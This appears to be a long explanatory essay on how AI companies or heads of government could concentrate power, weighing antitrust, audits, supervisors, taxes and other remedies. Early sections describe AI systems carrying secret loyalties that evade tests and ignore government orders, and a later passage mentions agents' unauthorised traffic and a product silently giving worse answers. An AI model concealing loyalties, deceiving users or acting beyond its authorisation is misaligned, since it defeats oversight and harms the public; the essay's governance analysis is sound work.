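Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, describes three ways someone might gain control of enough military AI to stage a coup. A state might openly train the systems to obey one official instead of the law. An attacker with a large advantage in computer security might hack them. Or the systems might have a secret loyalty, meaning they seem to behave as intended but actually serve one person or a small group.

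Secret loyalties are the most relevant risk here, because a company trains the AI systems that a government buys. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a chief executive who has AI systems pass on a secret loyalty to each new generation they help build. Years later, government offices and the armed forces might be using systems that answer to the executive. The executive might never have to order an attack, because it could be enough for the systems to ignore certain government orders.

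The executive would have to get this past the company's engineers, security staff and any outside evaluators, and the loyalty would have to survive later training and testing. Hadshar thinks audits of model behaviour and good internal security are promising defences. Audits would work less well if one company's AI were far more sophisticated than anything the auditors had, because they might then have to inspect the company's models using the company's own AI.

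The plan also requires AI that obeys reliably, and the Hugging Face breach showed that developers don't yet have it. An executive who secretly ordered today's systems to seize power would be taking an absurd risk. But companies have good reasons to fix this unreliability and are working hard to do so. If they succeed, AI will be much less likely to rebel by itself but much more useful to a person who wants to misuse it. Whether it refuses an unlawful order will then depend on whose rules it follows.

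A company's leaders might also gain control without a coup. Hadshar expects softer methods to matter a great deal, such as turning public opinion against opponents, making deals with other powerful organisations and spending enormous wealth on politics. In one of her examples, elections continue, but political parties use AI systems from big technology companies to choose their candidates, so voters can choose only among people those companies find acceptable. Gaining control this way requires less of a technical lead than defeating an army. It is also so similar to present-day lobbying that people might disagree about when it had gone too far.

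### Could insiders or the public stop it?

Employees are probably the most likely to notice a plot inside their company, and they could refuse to help or tell somebody. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses a policy for them called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under it, employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should stop working there immediately and explain their concerns to the media and governments.

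The blogger Scott Alexander opposes this policy. He wants to leave room for a plan in which careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their powerful AI safer, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. Buterin replies that this is effectively the same as an openly domineering plan, because both rely on good people getting dangerous AI before bad people do.

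Alexander wants a lead for the sake of safety, but his plan would create the situation Cotra fears, with one company far ahead and its best system unreleased. Employees who believe in the plan might see that as a success and not raise the alarm. Employees who reject it may already have resigned, as SURA asks them to, and would not be there to see what the company did next.

Employees' power also depends on the company needing them. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, but a company whose AI does most of its research could let them leave. This check is therefore strong now but would be much weaker by the time a company could challenge a state.

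Nearly everyone outside the company has a reason to object, including most powerful people, who would lose their own positions. Hadshar regards this as one of the best grounds for optimism. Her main worry is that people might not understand what was happening, because the technology was changing too quickly or because powerful people were deliberately confusing them. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, wants to give governments earlier warning through reports on how much of the AI research process companies have automated.

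### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates the likelihood of scenarios of this kind. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

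Heads of government play a part in most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that a company's own government could notice the growing danger and step in. (The wording could also mean all routes that include a company leader, but the reason given applies only to a company acting alone.)

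These numbers are largely judgement. They combine gut estimates with the results of a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. A political scientist explains in *We're all going to die?* that there are no past cases from which to calculate such odds, so the percentages can only express how confident somebody feels. Researchers also disagree about the ranking. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that among those who worry most about deliberate power grabs, some mainly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state.

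The conditions also make a large difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that AI systems will do what their controllers intend. For that person, the 23% becomes an overall chance of about 8%, and the 8% for companies alone becomes about 3%. Those are still very high chances of permanently losing self-government, so that person would have good reason to take precautions even without believing that any of these scenarios was likely.

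The argument for the lower company figure is convincing as long as the government can see what the company is doing. It would be much weaker if the company's best systems were secret, or if officials learned about them only from the company's own AI. The 8% figure therefore depends heavily on how much governments know, which they can change.

### When the company and the government work together

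The greatest obstacle to a company's takeover disappears if the head of government is a partner in it.

| | Company leader alone | Head of government alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings | The most capable AI | Legal authority, police and armed forces | All of these |
| Lacks | An army and the right to command one | AI that will carry out unlawful orders | Public consent |
| Main obstacle | The government | Courts, legislators, and officials or suppliers who refuse | Courts, legislators, and staff who refuse |

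Hadshar describes how a head of state might use AI to escape ordinary limits on power. The leader has government and military AI trained for personal loyalty, then cancels an election and relies on these systems to enforce the decision. Officials who would once have objected may already have lost their jobs to AI. A company could block or delay the plan by refusing to supply such systems, but it would have no reason to refuse if it had helped to make the plan.

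An alliance could also develop without a plot. The state needs chips, AI and satellites that only a few companies can supply, and the companies need contracts, permits and protection from foreign rivals. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after a scandal in November 2026, President Trump publicly pressed the board, arguing that American leadership in AI depended on Huang, and the company reversed the decision. Diário de Notícias' *Quando o Estado precisa dos multimilionários* treats the episode as evidence that each side depends on the other and that the state can apply pressure. The episode also shows that a president may regard one executive as too important to lose.

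This is a problem for anyone who hopes that governments and companies will restrain each other. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was more likely than a company takeover, with the president's officials deciding what the most powerful AI systems should value. A state-run project would remove the independent company that might seize power, but also a supplier that could refuse an unlawful order.

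### What if rulers no longer need people?

Dean Ball makes a broader argument that applies to both companies and governments. Ball works at OpenAI and made the argument in the launch post of his Strategic Futures team's blog, though he says the views are his own. He argues that every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers and police had to obey, civil servants had to run the state, and ordinary people had to earn the money that paid for it, so these groups could bargain for rights. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce most of the tax revenue, rulers may have little reason to bargain, and people could lose most of their influence even if they still vote.

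Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which the public loses influence without any conspiracy. In their scenario, companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of wages. Companies then use their wealth to encourage policies and attitudes that favour further automation. Managers and officials who resist lose out to those who don't. Ordinary competition leads both companies and governments to stop depending on the public, without any AI company overpowering its government.

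Governments that live on oil revenue also depend less on taxing their people's work, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found large amounts of oil, and it has remained one. Independence from taxpayers therefore doesn't destroy democracy by itself, at least where strong institutions came first. Norway still needs human soldiers and police, however, so its example is relevant only to the part of Ball's argument about money.

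AI may also make citizens more powerful. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their own past statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would help voters choose better leaders and catch dishonest ones earlier. Fact-checking wouldn't replace the power to strike or refuse an order, so it is most useful while elections still decide who governs.

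Ball works for one of the companies that could gain the most power from automation. An argument about states might distract from that, but he also writes that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy. He doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, because that would let any malicious individual harm thousands or millions of people. He wants a balance in which nobody can dominate the rest, and he says his team has more questions than answers about how to achieve it.

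### The company that ruled India

A private company has held the powers of a state before. In a 2026 column for Bloomberg, Gautam Mukunda compares AI developers to the British East India Company, founded in 1600. The company minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In 1765 it gained the right to tax Bengal, and it raised those taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* also compares SpaceX, which provides armies with satellite communications on the battlefield, to the East India Company.

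The East India Company is a good precedent for a company governing people who never agreed to it, but a much poorer one for a company overpowering its own government. It ruled territory months from London by sea, where the people had no vote in Britain. It held its trading privileges under a charter from the British state. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 Britain took over its territory and army. American AI developers have most of their staff and many of their data centres inside the United States, where the government can reach them much more easily.

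The East India Company's influence in Britain is a closer parallel. Mukunda reports that in the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held shares in the company or received payments from it. Britain was easily strong enough to restrain the company, but many of the members who would have had to vote for this were profiting from its success. A modern government could be in the same position if its finances, or its legislators' savings, came to depend on one AI company. Foreigners would probably suffer most, since they would have no vote in the only country able to control that company.

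The East India Company also depended on human soldiers, most of them Indian, and it lost its power because of a rebellion that began among those soldiers in 1857. An AI company with reliably obedient machines wouldn't face that danger, but no AI company has an army today, and a company could build one only if its government overlooked it.

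## Which public rules could check a few powerful firms?

Britain's Parliament took 173 years to begin supervising the East India Company. Governments won't have that long with AI companies, but they have more tools. They can restructure the market so that no firm is indispensable, regulate firms' behavior regardless of how many rivals they have, or redistribute what the firms earn. Each approach addresses a different problem, and some make another problem worse.

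### Laws, promises and orders in between

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight of AI. Ruberry (2026) describes it as self-regulatory in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The accord is voluntary, so no court can order a company to follow it.

A day later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an inquiry that does have legal force, because the agency can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced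 no formal action against either company. The inquiry also covers METR, which had analysed incidents for both companies.

The FTC studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in 2024, but its new inquiry is about risks to consumers, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. The inquiry could therefore lead to penalties or safer products without reducing any company's market power. It could also make the accord partly enforceable. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it might do the same if a company advertised outside audits and then skipped them, though a company could avoid that risk by promising less.

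Officials also make demands of AI companies that are neither laws nor voluntary commitments. A White House task force co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that when officials opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring, they had no specific authority to block it and no set threshold for doing so. Companies tend to comply because they fear what the government might do next. Making such demands is faster than passing legislation, but companies can't predict what officials will require, and the next president could drop the practice.

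| Rule | Who enforces it | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Competition agencies and courts | Law |
| Equal treatment of application makers | A regulator or courts | Proposal |
| Public compute | Public funding bodies | Programmes in the US and Europe |
| Research commons | Its funders | Proposal |
| Open-weight release | Nobody | Developer's choice |
| Independent audits | Depends on the law or contract | Promised in the accord; subject of SB 315 in Illinois |
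| Embedded evaluators | The companies themselves | Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Public records of who can stop a decision | Nobody at first | Proposal |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | Law; information requests sent |
| Sale of internal models; law-abiding models | An outside verifier | Proposals |
| Consumer protection | FTC | Law; inquiry open |
| Special taxes and public shareholding | Tax authorities or a public fund | Bills and proposals |
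| Windfall clause | Courts, as a contract | Proposal |

### Mergers and favouritism

Merger control lets an agency stop a company from buying a rival. The study of killer acquisitions in the drug industry suggests that companies try to avoid this review, since deals between firms with overlapping drugs clustered just below the size that required notification. But OpenAI and Anthropic became large mainly by building models, so agencies had no merger to block.

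A company can also acquire a rival's staff without buying the rival. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, a model developer, and paid it about $650 million, largely for a licence. Britain's competition authority decided that it could treat the deal as a merger, then cleared it. Regulators are now rewriting their notification rules, and the European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). In a bust, blocking a sale under stricter rules might force a struggling developer to close.

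Antitrust remedies against dominant firms arrive slowly. The US Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023 and won in April 2025. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the judge declined to make Google sell its ad exchange and instead imposed rules on its conduct, with six years of monitoring. During those three and a half years, the best AI model changed many times. A California law will ban monopolisation from 2027, giving the state another way to sue, though its courts may be no quicker.

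Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose a rule that would apply before a firm has monopolised anything. It would bar developers that sell access to their models from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality between their own applications and other companies'. It would also bar them from cutting off a customer for competing with them or using a customer's data to copy that customer's product. The precedents are the laws that made railways and telephone companies serve everyone on equal terms.

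Such a rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, charging it more or limiting its requests because a competitor might buy it, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*. In a similar case since then, OpenAI announced in August that it intended to end the programming tool Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, bought Cursor. A neutrality rule would protect Cursor's users, but it would also require OpenAI to supply a competitor's subsidiary.

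Equal pricing is harder to define than equal access. In the earlier example, a software firm pays a developer 60 per user for a model, spends 30 on its own work and faces the developer's rival product at a price of 85. If the developer's product also had to cover 60 for the model, it would cost 90, so a strict regulator would forbid the price of 85. The software firm could then survive, but customers would pay at least 5 more. American antitrust law generally doesn't prohibit this kind of price squeeze. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in a 2009 case about internet access, so Congress or the states would have to write a new rule.

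Developers would also need a safety exception, so that the law doesn't force them to sell hacking tools to every applicant. But a developer could then claim that a commercial refusal was a safety precaution, and someone with technical knowledge would have to judge whether that was true. Neither the US nor the EU currently has such a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars large platforms from favouring their own services, but the Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

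### Public compute, a research commons and open weights

Wheeler has also argued for open access to the inputs that new developers need. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the text of his speech to the European Parliament, identifies data, compute and models as three places where incumbents can keep competitors out. He cites a finding that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, and attributes this to switching costs. Switching may be easier than that suggests, since OpenRouter's users rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models, but closed models still receive the vast majority of revenue.

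Publicly funded compute would help researchers who can't afford their own. The US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC AI Factories already work on this principle. But even a public cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, enormous by university standards, would have less than 6% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That would be enough to test other people's models and try new methods, but probably not to train a rival to the best ones.

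In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions would share large-scale compute, advanced models and engineering support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the biggest companies' budgets, but he hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that the companies overlook.

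Anthropic introduced a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems, then reversed it after researchers protested. Konwinski's main argument is about who has the right to decide, and he thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed it did. He also argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in aviation and medicine, and that people find more errors when more of them can see the work.

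The comparison with aviation is only partly right. A published report on the cause of a crash helps every airline and hardly anyone else, but a paper that explains how a model designs a pathogen helps attackers as well as defenders. The commons would therefore need rules about what to publish, and the people who wrote those rules would be gatekeepers too. Konwinski's other precedent, the open internet, was also easier to start, because universities could adopt its protocols without buying a billion-dollar machine.

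Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls who can use that model. Outsiders can inspect the model, and customers can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. But the developer can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* concedes both points, although the firm invests in technology start-ups, many of which would benefit from free models. A law that required open release would also give hostile states the same models.

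Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that adopting only open weights or only public compute may be worse than adopting neither. If weights are open but compute is private, only the owners of large machines can examine the biggest models. If compute is public but the models are closed, whoever allocates the public machines becomes the new gatekeeper. He suggests linking the two, for example by requiring public computing centres to work with open-weight models. He gives no data to show that one remedy alone is worse than none, and a university with free compute but no open models still seems better off than one with neither. His warning about gatekeepers is sound, though, because national AI programmes have often ended up depending on a favoured domestic supplier.

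### Auditors, supervisors and public records

Rules on conduct address a different problem, which is that each developer largely judges its own safety. In an independent audit, an outsider compares what the company did with what the law or its own framework required. The Illinois bill SB 315 is one attempt to bring such audits to frontier AI. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test, but a careless company can still pass if its framework asks for easy tests.

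*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company should neither pay its overseer directly nor be able to dismiss it. It cites Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which earned millions from the company and approved the accounts that concealed its losses. The paper also mentions the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people. Boeing had done much of the plane's safety checking on the regulator's behalf.

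Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can see a problem as it develops, whereas an auditor usually arrives afterwards. Amodei compares them to the officials American regulators station in large banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that a company can do this without coordinating with competitors.

Rosenbacke and his co-authors think the comparison with banks makes the companies' plan look better than it is. A bank has no choice about paying its supervisor, who can question it, warn it, give it orders and, if necessary, restrict its business. An AI evaluator can investigate and publish but can't stop anything. Rosenbacke and his co-authors propose paying evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to, and letting a supervisor halt training runs above a set size, releases above a set capability,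 and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A contract could create this power, but they expect it to last only if a law supports it.

A supervisor with strong powers may not use them. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller steps, but the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor who stopped a frontier training run would face far more pressure, because a false alarm could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, and even a justified stop might look like a false alarm.

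Their October 2026 paper proposes that companies begin with a much smaller step, a public record of who can stop a decision. Before any important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. Afterwards it would add what happened. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible, but objectors' names would stay private. Each company would also publish a map of who can stop training, a release or a running agent, and who can override them.

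The paper also considers how long a company takes to build a model and how long independent reviewers take to check it. Suppose building takes two months and checking takes three, and a single team reviews the models in turn. The team finishes reviewing the sixth model in month 20, when the company has just completed the tenth. Hiring more teams would shorten the queue, but each review would still end a month after the next model was ready.

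Any company could publish all this tomorrow without slowing down or revealing how its models work, which makes the proposal easy to adopt but rather weak. A company could truthfully report that nobody outside it can stop anything, and face no consequences. The record would still be useful to a regulator or a court after an accident. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its importance until an audit in July. A record would show who decided in the meantime that the traffic could wait.

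In support, Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. But most of these mechanisms lasted, and such lists leave out the single rules that led nowhere, of which there have presumably been many.

### What Brussels can do

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

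If Anthropic's full-year revenue were twice its first-half revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be roughly $1 billion, which the company spent on compute and infrastructure about every nine days in the third quarter. A fine that size would hurt but wouldn't change the company's plans, so the power to withdraw a model is the more serious threat.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins. It has gone no further so far, but Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says formal proceedings could start in December or January. The Act makes exceptions for research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology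 laws to target American firms, so the Commission also has to consider how Washington would respond.

### Cotra's two proposals

Audits and fines don't address the possibility of a company secretly developing AI far beyond everyone else's. For this, Ajeya Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

The sales rule would stop a company from keeping its best tools to itself. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that this withholding has already begun, as the best current model becomes the main tool for building the next one. If capability doubled every month, a company that had to sell a model after two weeks instead of three months would have a model 1.4 times as capable as its customers' instead of eight times.

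But companies sometimes have good reasons to delay selling a model. Under a strict version of the rule, Anthropic would have had to choose between selling Mythos to everyone and not using it at all, even to repair software. A company could also evade the rule by charging a billion dollars a month or claiming to have no spare compute. A more workable version would require sales to approved defenders, safety researchers and perhaps competitors under government supervision. That would preserve part of the benefit, but it would bring back the problem of deciding who gets approval. Under either version, the company would still keep the weights and decide how much compute its own copies receive.

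Training models to obey the law addresses secret loyalties. A law-abiding model would refuse to help a chief executive rig an election, and Cotra would add internal controls to prevent anyone from secretly training it to do otherwise. This training is less helpful against a government that writes the laws. Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance of Americans partly because the law might not forbid every form of it, and a model trained only to obey the law might have helped. Developers would also have to decide which country's law applies and what the model should do when courts disagree, as they did over Anthropic's supply-chain label.

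Both proposals need an outside party to verify compliance, as Cotra says. An inspector could compare the models running on a company's machines with its price list. Finding a hidden loyalty is much harder, because a model might behave perfectly in every test the inspector thought of. The obedience rule is therefore both more important and easier for a dishonest company to evade.

### Taxes, public shares and the windfall clause

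A tax on unusually large profits would spread the gains beyond shareholders, and governments already know how to collect taxes. But the tax wouldn't make a company more careful. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a firm 5 in sales and saved it only 1 in expected losses. After a 50% tax, those figures become 2.5 and 0.5, so the firm still releases the model without the delay.

A profits tax might speed up the AI race. Anthropic's operating profit is tiny compared with what it plans to spend on expansion. If the government taxed half of that profit, the company could avoid the tax by spending the money on more research, which it can usually deduct. Very high rates strengthen this incentive to spend. The American tax on excess profits reached 95% during the Second World War, and at that rate a company that wastes $100 loses only $5 after tax. A tax on compute would avoid this problem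 and slow development somewhat, but it would fall on a hospital's drug research as well as on a frontier training run unless legislators exempted smaller users.

Public shareholding gives citizens part of the gains, but it can make a government reluctant to impose a costly pause, as the debate over OpenAI's offer of 5% showed. It also raises a question about losses. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (no relation to the senator) argue for nationalising both companies if investors abandon them. They think market incentives have turned the companies away from their founders' promises to serve the public.

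Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* proposes that the government refuse any rescue. It notes that OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025, then retreated after public anger. Suppose a data-centre project has an even chance of earning 100 or losing 120. It loses 10 on average, so investors should reject it. But if they expect the government to cover all but 20 of any loss, they will build it, because they would gain 40 on average while taxpayers would lose 50. If the government does rescue a company, it could at least take shares in return and wipe out the existing owners, which would remove most of the incentive to gamble.

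*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies promise, before they are rich, to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits ever become a substantial part of the world economy. In one of its illustrations, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above that.

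World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing under the clause until its yearly profit passed $120 billion. At a profit of $2.4 trillion, it would owe about $11 billion on the part below $1.2 trillion and $240 billion on the rest. The clause's main attraction is that signing costs almost nothing today, because such profits are so unlikely. But a company whose profit equaled 2% of world output would have strong reasons to renegotiate and the legal resources to do it. In 2019, OpenAI's first outside investors agreed to cap their returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The company dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before anyone had reached it.

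### When caution looks like a cartel

Many of these remedies aim to give the leading companies more competition. Cotra points out that keeping several companies at the same level would prevent any one from becoming too powerful, but would leave each with less time for safety. The race model predicts the same in most cases. A government that breaks up concentrated power could therefore increase the chance of an accident.

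The conflict is less severe for some remedies than for others. A neutrality rule adds competitors among firms that build medical or legal software on existing models, and those firms aren't racing to train the most powerful system. Merger control mostly preserves the existing number of developers. Public compute adds a competitor to the race if it is used to train a frontier model, but not if it is used for safety tests. Open weights help trailing developers catch up with the leaders, so they probably intensify the race the most.

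Companies could escape the race by slowing down together, but competition law makes this legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule would carry much less legal risk.

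Companies that agree to limit competition may violate antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In the 1970s a professional society forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and competitors may not decide otherwise. One antitrust expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November thinks this ruling arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

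The rule is harsh, but it exists because a cartel and a safety agreement can look identical. Suppose a joint delay saves the companies 20 in research costs and deprives their customers of better products worth 30. Society gains 30 if the delay also prevents 40 worth of expected harm to the public, but loses 7 if it prevents only 3. The companies gain 20 in both cases, so their enthusiasm for the agreement is not evidence that it benefits society.

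Any company may still slow down by itself, but it faces legal risk if it appears to have agreed to do so with its rivals. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of its proposal (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Nine days after the essay appeared, the Associated Press reported on a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of a secret agreement, but the potential damages are large. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 a month for six months, the loss would be $120 million, which American law would triple to $360 million in damages.

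### What a narrow exemption would need

Accounts of what the companies want differ. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for joint safety measures, while Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because competitors can probably share most safety information already. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that exchanging technical data about computer attacks was unlikely to break the law, as long as companies left out prices, output and business plans.

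Officials from both parties have resisted going further. Ferguson said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who held that role in September, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

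Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an antitrust exemption but favoured official guidance, such as having the Justice Department review a planned agreement and state in a letter whether it would sue. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)).

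Guidance should be enough for sharing software flaws, incident reports and test methods. It wouldn't be enough for a joint pause. A letter from the Justice Department doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs have already sued. If a government wants companies to be able to pause together, it will need a statute. To keep that statute from protecting an ordinary cartel, it would have to include at least these conditions:

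- It names what companies may agree on, such as a minimum wait before using a new model for AI research, and excludes prices, customers and wages.
- A public body approves each agreement after examining the risk, attends the meetings and publishes a record.
- Outside evaluators verify that members keep to the agreement.
- Any developer can join on equal terms, and members may not use the agreement to deny outsiders chips or models.
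- It protects approved conduct from private and state lawsuits, and nothing else.
- It expires after a year or two unless Congress renews it.

Two American laws offer partial models for rules on cooperation between AI companies, though neither was written for competitors who want to do less research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it ends triple damages for projects that companies register. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence.

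It would be simpler for legislators to impose the delay themselves. If the law made every developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, as Amodei now suggests, the companies wouldn't need to reach an agreement, and a reckless company couldn't opt out. One of the Chamber's experts favoured binding rules, arguing that developers have shown they lack the incentive to protect the public. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies again called for tighter rules on 30 November. An exemption is mainly a substitute for legislation that Congress hasn't passed, although Congress would have to pass the exemption too.

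### Rules that only large firms can afford

When big companies ask for regulation, their critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of wanting federal rules to shield it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule can help both Anthropic and the public, so it is better to judge a rule by whom it would burden. A mandatory wait for the most capable models would mostly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals, while newcomers would bear most of the burden of a licence for every model.

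Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.06% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-half rate, 4% for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and half for a start-up that earns $40 million. The start-up would probably close or sell itself to a larger company, which would leave the market more concentrated.

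California avoids this by placing its heavier duties on developers above the revenue threshold. But revenue measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. A small, well-funded laboratory with no sales could train a model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos does. It would be safer to base duties on capability and help small developers with the cost. If evaluators were paid from a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, each developer could contribute in proportion to its revenue. At 0.1% of revenue, the start-up would pay $40,000 and Anthropic more than $30 million.

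Rules can also protect old technology. The Civitas Institute argues that heavy regulation may lock in less safe designs, because regulators look harder at new risks than at familiar ones. If a law required a test suited to today's language models, a safer kind of system might fail it. Laws that specify a result rather than a method are more flexible, but they leave more to the regulator's judgment, which companies will try to influence.

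Large AI developers have an advantage over the public in shaping these rules. Eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll that CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites. But few of those adults will ever read a draft rule, while a developer can send experts to every meeting and may later hire the official who runs it. Publishing records of those meetings, paying regulators enough that they stay, and funding independent researchers who can contradict the companies would all help. Each measure costs very little compared with the sums at stake, but legislators would have to keep funding it in years when nothing had gone wrong.
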